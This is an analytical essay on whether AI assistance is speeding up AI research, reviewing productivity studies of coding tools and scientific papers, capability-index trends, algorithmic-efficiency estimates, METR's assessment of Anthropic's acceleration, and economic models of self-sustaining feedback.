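Economists such as Cunningham and colleagues use reported uplift to judge how strongly AI contributes to its own development. Better data would settle some of the disagreement. Cunningham (2025) shows that measuring how people divide their time before and after AI would reveal how easily they substitute one kind of work for another. Laboratories could collect this data from their own staff. METR also recommends that laboratories ask managers, who may judge the value of an employee's work more soberly than the employee does. For its own next survey, METR suggests offering people money to give up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them.

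## When output multiplies, do finished results multiply too?

Outsiders can find out how much code an AI laboratory writes, but not how many of its experiments produce useful results. Software companies and universities leave fuller records. GitHub shows when developers write code and release new versions, app stores count downloads, and journals and archives list scientists' papers.

### From lines of code to downloads

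*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools. It combined the public record of their work with Microsoft's data on which tools they used. Some adopted autocomplete, which suggests code as they type. Others adopted interactive agents, which edit and run code while the developer watches, or autonomous agents, which work on a task independently and return finished changes.

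Because these tools were not assigned at random, the researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been about equally active on the same date one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 may have used it privately. The table shows how much each kind of output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review before they become part of the project.

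| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,600% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | about +30% |

The 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases are not quite comparable, because the release figure leaves out autonomous agents. Without them, commits rose by about 145%. The release estimate also covers only developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption, so it excludes anyone who used AI to finish a first release. However, most of the evidence for more releases comes from Claude Code, whose users released 29% more. The estimates for the other two agents were close to zero.

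People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make any tool look useful. To check this, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a 23% rise, far below the 109% for interactive agents. But the average developer in the sample was not a busy professional, and interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, compared with 62% among the most active.

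Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a chain of six stages, each of which combines the output of the stage before with human effort. It is the logic of Amdahl's law applied repeatedly. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage produces

*G* = (θ*A*^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

times as much. Here θ is the elasticity of a stage's output with respect to what it receives from the previous stage. The elasticity of substitution, σ, expresses how easily more of that material can make up for a lack of human effort. At σ = 0 the two must come in fixed proportions, and a higher σ makes it easier to do without people.

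The values θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 fit the autocomplete data best, so ρ = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, which gives (0.75 × 3.28^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3) = 1.54 for the next stage, files. Putting 1.54 back into the formula gives 1.30 for commits, and applying it three more times gives 1.09 for releases, compared with a measured 1.10.

With these values, unlimited free code would raise releases by only 9.5%, a gain that autocomplete had almost achieved. Interactive agents did better because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The researchers call their model highly stylised, and they fit two parameters to only five measured gains. The model also assumes that human effort stays fixed at every stage, but developers who type less can spend more time reviewing.

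Apple's app store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000, and a long decline in new apps on Google's app store ended. But the total use of each month's new apps and extensions, measured by ratings or downloads in their first three months, did not rise in any of these stores.

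In Apple's App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps mostly fail to reach users, which is a little too strong. If the number of new apps doubled while the share that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number that reached ten still rose by a third. Some of the extra apps probably found small audiences, but not enough to raise total use. The researchers cannot tell whether the extra apps were worse than earlier ones or competed for the same limited attention.

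### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told staff to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company judged progress by merged pull requests per engineer and set no limit on spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 802 of the company's developers, who submitted 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

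The average active developer at the company He and colleagues studied submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. They attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI after comparing each adopter with colleagues in the same month, which removes effects shared across the company. This estimate is uncertain because their basic method gives an average gain of 42% after adoption, while two stricter methods give 14% and 18%, the latter not statistically significant. The stricter methods may miss some of AI's effect because they treat the steep companywide rise in early 2026 as a general trend.

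Staff do not seem to have raised their pull request count by splitting work into smaller pieces, which is one way to meet a target of doubling it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. However, none of these checks measures how much the code achieved, and pull requests may have grown only because AI writes longer code.

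The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 but 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This fits METR's finding that developers on large, mature projects worked more slowly with AI.

Review did not keep up with the increase in output. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on about 39% of pull requests before the target and 21% by the end.

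People withdrew less attention from reviewing than these percentages suggest. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, a 21% share is about 1.7 times as many reviews with comments as before. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number per person rose only slightly. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. People seem to have kept up the careful reviewing they already did, and approved most of the additional code without comment or left it to AI.

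The company saw no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change did not rise. But a high merge rate is weak evidence of quality once reviewers approve most changes without comment, and neither measure would detect code that works now but will be hard to maintain later.

This company's result is compatible with the GitHub study, where pull requests also more than doubled and most of the gain disappeared afterwards. The company's use of AI was light by an AI lab's standards. Its spending on Claude Code rose twentyfold in nine months, to $856 per developer per month, but by August 2026 the median member of OpenAI's research staff used more than $856 worth of AI in two days.

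### More papers

Scientific papers are closer than apps to what an AI laboratory produces. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They built a detector that compares the words in an abstract with those in abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5, and treated authors as AI users from the first paper it flagged.

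After their first flagged paper, authors posted more papers than similar authors without one. The increase was 36% on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% in a biology archive and 60% in a social science archive. It was largest, at up to 89%, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. This suggests that AI saved time mainly on writing in English, so the extra papers are weak evidence that AI sped up the research itself.

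Some of the rise may come from the method. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written abstracts, an author who writes two papers in a year without AI has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag, and one who writes ten has about a 40% chance. The method will therefore tend to date "adoption" to the start of a productive period even for authors who never used AI. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes tests by Renault and colleagues that produced similar increases when AI had no effect. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that AI caused the rise.

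They also compared writing with quality, using later publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure of quality. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. Editors can therefore no longer use polished writing to pick out good work, just as they have more papers to read. The findings do not establish that AI-assisted papers are worse on average.

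*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* later accepted, searched 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025 and found about 311,000 that used AI in the research, most often older methods such as image-recognition networks. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

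These ratios compare different people, and ambitious or well-funded scientists may have been quicker to take up AI. The advantage persists when Hao and colleagues compare scientists with similar early careers, but that comparison cannot remove every difference. The result therefore does not show that AI triples a scientist's output.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a language model to place papers in an abstract space, with similar papers close together, and then calculated how wide an area a sample of papers covered. Papers that used AI covered 4.63% less area than other papers, and the narrowing appeared in more than 70% of some two hundred subfields. Papers that built on AI-assisted work also engaged with each other 22% less. AI-assisted research clustered where data were plentiful, while a topic's popularity and funding explained almost none of the pattern.

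Kusumegi and colleagues, by contrast, found that scientists who used AI cited more books, and more recent and less famous papers. Both results can be true, since scientists may read more widely and still crowd into the same problems, and the studies cover different kinds of AI. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers that used AI were 16.1 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for unusual combinations of existing knowledge, but only 5.0 points more likely to introduce new terms. Applying a neural network to a geological problem may count as an unusual combination even if it doesn't lead to a discovery.

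Most of this evidence predates agents that can do research themselves, and researchers' use of AI is changing quickly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a rise in the share of mathematics preprints that disclose substantive use of AI, from about 1% in March 2026 to 14% in the first part of August.

The best-known evidence that AI multiplies discoveries has been discredited. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper claimed that a large American company had randomly introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists, who then discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Prominent economists praised it, and newspapers reported it widely. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and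 asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The paper is also no longer evidence for its other claim, that the best scientists gained most because they could judge which of the AI's suggestions to pursue.

### Would a laboratory lose as much on the way?

The GitHub developers who started using interactive agents wrote about eight times as many lines of code, a rise similar to Anthropic's, but released only 20% more software. If AI research worked like other software development, Anthropic's code output could have risen this much with very little additional progress.

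Releases and downloads are poor stand-ins for research results, however. An app needs customers who hear about it and prefer it to what they have, whereas a training method that saves 5% of the compute is useful to the laboratory as soon as somebody confirms that it works. The fact that downloads did not rise is therefore almost irrelevant to AI research. Release counts also don't measure how much each release improves. A company that releases two models a year could double the improvement in each without changing its release count.

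Review and selection are harder to dismiss, because a laboratory also has to decide which changes are correct and which are worth keeping. It can automate some of this more easily than a software company can. If an agent claims to have made training code faster, a timer and correctness tests will largely verify the claim. Tests help much less in deciding whether an experiment supports the conclusion an agent drew from it.

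Evidence from peer review suggests that AI can take on part of that judgement. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Three AI reviewers criticised 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only 46.3% of the panel's specific criticisms. Most of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct. However, the AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 20.9%, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers, so adding more AI reviewers brings fewer new criticisms than adding people would.

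*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes an AI research conference that tried AI reviews alongside human ones. In a survey afterwards, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, and 49.4% thought the AI reviews had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said an AI review had changed their assessment of a paper.

Selection matters more in research than in ordinary software, because one excellent idea can make up for a hundred failures. If each idea has a 1% chance of being a breakthrough, a lab that tries 100 has a 63% chance of at least one. Trying 250 raises that to 92%. But if the extra 150 are ideas researchers would previously have rejected, each with a 0.1% chance, the figure rises only to 68%. The lab must also recognise the breakthrough among two and a half times as many results.

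The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is probably too optimistic. If agents concentrate on problems with plentiful data and easy tests, as the scientists in Hao and colleagues' sample did, many of the agents' attempts will succeed or fail together.

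## Has AI progress sped up, and is AI's help the cause?

If AI-assisted research speeds up AI progress, models should be improving faster than before, and by most measures they have been since 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, the ECI, rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. The earlier rate depends partly on scores for pre-2023 models, which Epoch AI considers highly uncertain.

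Growth has been steady since the break. Epoch AI measures 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 167, a rise of about 16 points a year. The leading companies greatly increased their use of coding agents over those thirteen months, but the best public models improved at almost the same pace as before.

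Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40% in October 2024 on Epoch AI's estimate. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's revised estimates for 2026, puts the growth at tenfold a year, a doubling roughly every three and a half months. Epoch AI compared four measures of capability, including the ECI, the time horizon and a combined index of mathematics tests, and found that three had accelerated.

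However, the time horizon is of little use for judging progress in 2026. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, which Anthropic quotes METR as saying is "at the upper end" of what it can measure without new tasks. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable. Because the set has no task over 30 hours, models with true horizons of 40 and 80 hours would get similar results. Even if progress had doubled in speed since the spring of 2026, this measure could easily fail to show it.

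### Why progress sped up in 2024

AI's help with research is unlikely to explain a break in April 2024. Anthropic released Claude Code ten months later, and in the first half of 2025 AI tools were still slowing down the experienced developers in METR's trial. The most likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Companies train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

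Models without this kind of reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with 14 for the reasoning models at the frontier. The old rate was 8, so reasoning models could account for the whole acceleration. The comparison probably exaggerates their effect, because companies have presumably put less effort into non-reasoning models. The first reasoning models also came out five months after progress sped up, and Epoch AI claims only that the two roughly coincide.

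Reinforcement learning may have temporarily sped up AI progress. A company that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold with little effect on its total budget. Once the share reaches 50%, the company can at most double it before it needs more chips. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable part of spending on compute. If that source of growth is already weakening, something else must be sustaining the steady rise of the ECI, possibly help from AI.

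Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that total staff at the leading laboratories doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Such growth can sustain a constant pace of progress, but it would explain an acceleration only if the growth itself had sped up around 2024. Outsiders can't easily check whether it did, because good data on training compute become scarce around then.

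### Better methods or more chips

AI helps research mainly by improving methods, so algorithmic efficiency should be a better guide to its effect than the ECI, which also rises when a company buys more chips. Nobody outside the laboratories can observe efficiency directly, so researchers estimate it as a residual. They take the total gain in capability, subtract what the extra compute would have achieved with the old methods, and credit the rest to better algorithms. Economists measure a country's productivity growth in much the same way, as the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

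In the simplest version, capability depends on *A* × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. Suppose a company uses 4 times as much compute as last year, and its new model performs as well as last year's methods would have with 12 times as much. Efficiency has then tripled, since 12/4 = 3. If the company actually used 8 times as much compute, efficiency has grown only 1.5 times. An error in estimating compute therefore causes an error in the estimate of *A*, and compute estimates are least certain for models since 2024, the period in which coding agents could have made a difference.

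The residual also includes improvements that few people would call algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, including better filtering of text and the material that companies spend large sums on for the later stages of training.

Published estimates differ widely, partly because they cover different things. Ho and colleagues (2024) and Gundlach and colleagues (2025) studied pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and Ho (2026) tried to cover the whole process, including reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues collect all four estimates. Epoch AI separately combined benchmark results with training compute data and found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The last column of the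 table uses Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, in which the ECI rises by 6.5 times the natural logarithm of the gain.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Equivalent ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Pretraining | 1.5x | 2.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | Pretraining | 2.5x | 6.0 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3x | 7.1 |
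| Whitfill and colleagues | Whole process | 3.5x | 8.1 |
| Epoch AI | Benchmark results of frontier models | 6x | 11.6 |
| Ho | Whole process | 10x | 15.0 |

By the same conversion, compute that grows four- to fivefold a year adds 9 or 10 points. A threefold gain in efficiency brings the total to 16 or 17 points a year, close to what Epoch AI observes. A tenfold gain would bring it to about 25, far more than the index has risen. Either training compute has grown much more slowly since 2024, or the tenfold figure measures something the index only partly captures. Estimates of the efficiency gain vary so widely that an outsider could not detect AI's contribution by watching the residual. A change in the estimate from threefold to sixfold might mean that research had become far more productive, or only that somebody had used a different method.

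Gundlach and colleagues' paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, raises a deeper problem. Cunningham and colleagues think it shows conclusively that the formula *A* × *T* is wrong, because much of the progress has appeared only at large scale. They illustrate this with an extreme alternative:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *C* is capability and min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two numbers. Take a laboratory with *A* = 10 and *T* = 10, so that *C* = 100. If AI agents then raise *A* to 1,000, capability stays at 100, because the laboratory lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. When it later raises *T* to 100, capability jumps to 10,000. Anyone who estimates efficiency as *C*/*T* would see no progress in the first year and a tenfold gain in the second, when the only change was more chips.

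Reality is presumably less extreme, but if it is at all similar, agents could greatly improve algorithms with little effect on released models until more compute arrived. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation for the same findings, in which companies expected to have ever more compute, so they looked for methods that help at large scale and had little reason to look for others. If so, a company short of chips could have its agents look for methods that work at the scale it already has.

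### Anthropic's test for a twofold acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its commitments for handling the risks of more capable models, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI development. In its system cards, the company tests for this by assessing whether AI's help has doubled the pace of progress and whether the faster pace has lasted.

The test measures results, which avoids a weakness in Anthropic's earlier reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its case. METR thought the staff survey behind it was weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and people's known difficulty in judging their own productivity. It also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before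 it could do all of the work. A company's models could double its pace even if they couldn't replace its researchers.

Anthropic measures the pace with its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. It fits one straight line to the scores of its best models up to a chosen date and another to the scores of its best models after that date, then divides the second slope by the first. By Anthropic's account, the line up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released afterwards, was 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error, but it was weaker than Mythos Preview and so did not count towards the frontier.

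A single model above the line is poor evidence of a lasting change, because a company can produce one by training a much larger model than usual, after which progress may return to its old rate from a higher starting point. Anthropic did not consider the threshold crossed in April, and in August it still saw no doubling. But the estimates kept rising. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7 times.

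On 5 November 2026 METR published the first outside assessment made with access to a laboratory's internal data. Its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed staff and saw data on training and compute, as well as results from unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the unreleased models included three whose training finished between July and October. With those three models' scores included, the AECI had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

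METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration is a much weaker claim. Faster growth in experimental compute, staff or spending on data could also explain the acceleration, and METR stressed that the 80% figure was very uncertain.

On these central figures, Anthropic would fall slightly short of its own test. A pace of 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of the confidence interval and 2.4 at the top. But according to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Her reading is easier to defend if the policy concerns the total pace than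 if it counts only the part due to AI.

The staff's own estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and individual productivity gains do not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If both numbers were right, a twelvefold gain in individual productivity would have accompanied a twofold gain in the pace of progress.

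METR gave several reasons why even 1.9 might be too high. One is that benchmarks consist of tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that the estimate of the earlier rate may be too low, which would inflate the ratio. If the true earlier rate had been 17 AECI points a year instead of 13.6, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.5.

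Readers also can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands in relation to its policy. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

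METR seems unlikely to have exaggerated in Anthropic's favour. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Some METR staff had also expected less acceleration. thezvi mentions that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows these questions closely, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

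### Naam and Amodei

In September 2026, two months before METR's report, the futurist Ramez Naam accepted in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that AI was already helping to improve AI, and he expected very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he found no evidence that this help was strong enough to make progress feed on itself, which he thought would take feedback 5 to 10 times stronger. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, from the blog that published Naam's post, lists among his main arguments that the rate of AI progress showed no sign of accelerating.

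In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same month, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". He asked companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Amodei had access to Anthropic's unreleased models and Naam did not, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Amodei also had commercial and political reasons to describe Anthropic's technology as powerful, so his claim is not sufficient evidence on its own.

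Naam had a good case based on public models. The ECI frontier had risen by 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, with no visible acceleration when agents came into wide use. An observer could explain Mythos Preview as a single jump, after which progress returned to its old rate. thezvi, who was always sceptical of that explanation, accepts that it was valid for anyone looking only at released models, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out.

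METR's findings count against Naam's claim about the rate of progress, but only for one company. A company can improve faster while it catches up with its rivals, even if the frontier of the whole field moves no faster. Todd made a similar point about revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* in May 2026. He wrote that Anthropic was making the whole industry's revenue accelerate, but that its growth might slow to the industry's rate now that it had caught up with OpenAI. If progress on unreleased models at other companies had also sped up, as Amodei's phrase "across the industry" implies, the public index should rise faster when those models come out.

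Todd also looked for signs of faster progress outside the benchmarks. If algorithms improve quickly while the supply of chips grows slowly, each chip can do more valuable work, and companies should bid up the price of renting one. He found that prices might be rising in this way. Rental prices are only a rough guide, since they also rise when more people want to use AI. In May, Todd thought that overall, AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

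### Could AI be holding the pace steady?

AI could be contributing even if the trend line were perfectly straight, because research may be getting harder at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the laboratories' staff and experimental compute roughly tripled each year, while algorithmic efficiency also tripled each year without speeding up. Keeping that pace apparently took three times the staff and compute every year. If growth in staff and compute slowed and AI made up the difference, the line would stay straight even though AI was doing a large part of the work.

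Two imaginary laboratories each need three times last year's research effort to keep their pace, and both divide their spending equally between staff and experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of total effort as an average of the growth in each input, weighted by its share of spending. They use these weights because a company that spends sensibly will spend more on the inputs that contribute more. With equal shares, total effort grows by the square root of the product of the two inputs' growth factors.

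| Growth over one year | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 3x | 1.5x |
| Experimental compute | 3x | 2x |
| Effort from staff and compute | 3x | 1.7x |
| Effort needed for a steady pace | 3x | 3x |
| Contribution left for AI | None | 1.7x |

If both laboratories keep their pace, their models' scores will rise along the same line. But losing their AI tools would slow laboratory B and not laboratory A. An analyst couldn't tell the two apart from the scores alone, and would need to know how fast each input had grown and what share of the budget it took.

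The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's test. METR's 80% is a share of the increase over the old pace. If Anthropic would have slowed down without AI, the right comparison is a pace below the old one, and AI's true effect in 2026 is larger than the 1.7 calculated above. Another problem is that the last eight months of the baseline came after the release of Claude Code and may already include some help from AI.

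*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that laboratories, governments and outside researchers could track. Several would help to tell laboratory A from laboratory B. The number of researchers shows whether human effort is still growing, and the distribution of compute shows how much goes to experiments, final training runs and running agents. Chan and colleagues consider both fairly easy for a company to track, along with the capital share, which is the part of R&D spending that goes to things such as chips instead of people. They put more weight on combinations of measures than on any single one. For example, a rising capital share might mean that agents are replacing staff or that staff are running bigger experiments, and the distribution of compute could show which.

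Records of how researchers spend their time would also help, though they take more effort to collect. If researchers have handed their coding to AI and now spend most of the day planning and checking, headcount no longer measures the same input as before. Companies may refuse to publish some of this data because it is commercially sensitive, as Anthropic's redactions show. For such cases, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals.

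Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, what fraction of R&D spending goes to each input, and how many technical advances come from AI. Data on the training compute of models since 2024 would remove the largest error in the residual. Estimates of efficiency at several scales would show how much of the gain depends on having more chips. They found no spending data for the compute that companies use to run research agents, although this input should have grown fastest.

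OpenAI has since released something close to the first item on that list. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, in November 2026 it published how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time, and suggested that other companies do the same so that the industry could use the measure to pace itself. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It does not depend on a choice of benchmarks, and combined with each model's training compute it would give a direct estimate of pretraining efficiency. However, it would miss gains from reinforcement learning, which probably produced the acceleration of 2024.

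Better records would narrow the explanations, but an experiment could test AI's effect directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model raises research productivity. A laboratory could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare what they achieve with the same compute. Researchers who refuse to work without AI, as many in METR's second trial did, might accept a six-month-old model. It would be easier to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Their answers would be guesses, but would help show whether the laboratory is short of the kind of labour that AI can supply.

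## How strong must the feedback be to sustain itself?

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the pace may now stay where it is, because a better tool speeds up a team only once. For the pace to keep rising, each improvement must help produce the next by enough to more than offset research getting harder. *Self-sustaining acceleration* is progress that keeps speeding up through AI's own contribution, with no growth in human labour or compute. Cunningham and colleagues prefer this term to "recursive self-improvement", which some people use for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for research that AI does entirely by itself.

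Cunningham and colleagues show that progress could slow down even if AI did all of the research. This would happen if each improvement raised the difficulty of finding the next one by more than it raised AI's ability to find it. So a machine able to design better machines wouldn't necessarily set off an "intelligence explosion", although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

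### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Older models of economic growth assumed that a fixed number of researchers could produce steady growth for ever, and that twice as many would double the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this did not fit the record of industrialised countries. His alternative, which economists have since applied to AI, is

growth rate of *A* = θ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β).

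Here *A* is the level of technology, which for AI means algorithmic efficiency, *L* is the amount of research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually at most 1, because people doing research at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If both exponents are 1, doubling *A* halves the rate at which a team of a given size improves it, and the team has to double in size to restore the old rate.

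For growth to stay steady, *L*^λ has to rise as fast as *A*^β, which happens when *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *L*. The ratio λ/β is the *return to research*, the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Economists can estimate it from the two growth rates without knowing λ and β separately.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research productivity was falling everywhere they looked. Doubling computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An earlier version of the paper (Bloom and colleagues, 2017) estimated that American research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while the growth it produced had fallen by a little under half.

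But the return to research can be high even when ideas get much harder to find. In the 2017 version, chip density grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, so research effort must have grown by about 6.8% a year to keep growth steady. That implies a return of 35/6.8, or about 5. If better chips had added to research effort in proportion to their density, effort would have grown by about 35% a year, far more than the 6.8% needed.

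### From efficiency to capability and back

In Jones's equation people do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues add two links: better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. They treat research effort as a single quantity that combines staff, experimental compute and AI agents. Acceleration sustains itself if

*r* × ε × *c* > 1.

The first term, *r*, is the return to research. The second, ε, is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the ECI. The third, *c*, is the number of points the ECI gains when efficiency grows about 2.7-fold (a rise of 1 in its natural logarithm).

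Suppose *r* is 1, *c* is 6.5, and each ECI point adds 9% to research effort. If efficiency rises by 10%, the next model scores about 0.65 points higher, which adds about 6% to research effort. But with a return of 1, the laboratory now needs 10% more effort to maintain its old pace. Unless it also adds people or chips, progress slows. If each point added 16% instead of 9%, AI would supply slightly more than the 10% needed, and progress would speed up.

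A loop below the threshold still amplifies progress. In the example, the first 10% gain leads to a further 6%, then 3.6%, then about 2%, and the gains eventually add up to about 25%. If the product of the three terms were 0.5, the total would be twice the first gain. With the same product, if staff and experimental compute kept growing at their old rates and training compute stayed fixed, the pace of algorithmic progress would double and then stop rising. The faster progress that METR measured at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a loop that cannot sustain acceleration.

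Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently derived a similar condition. He calls his measure a reproduction number, the term epidemiologists use for how many people each infected person infects. He points out that rapid progress doesn't show that the number exceeds 1, since a company can also speed up progress by adding researchers and chips. The number can also exceed 1 without rapid progress, because a loop just above the threshold may at first amplify too slowly for anyone to notice.

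Burtsev also multiplies the potential gain from better AI by the share of that gain that survives the development process. If half of what AI could contribute fails in testing, waits for review or never reaches the next model, the feedback loop is half as strong. The losses that other industries see between code and finished products would also weaken the loop if they occurred in AI laboratories.

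### Putting in the numbers

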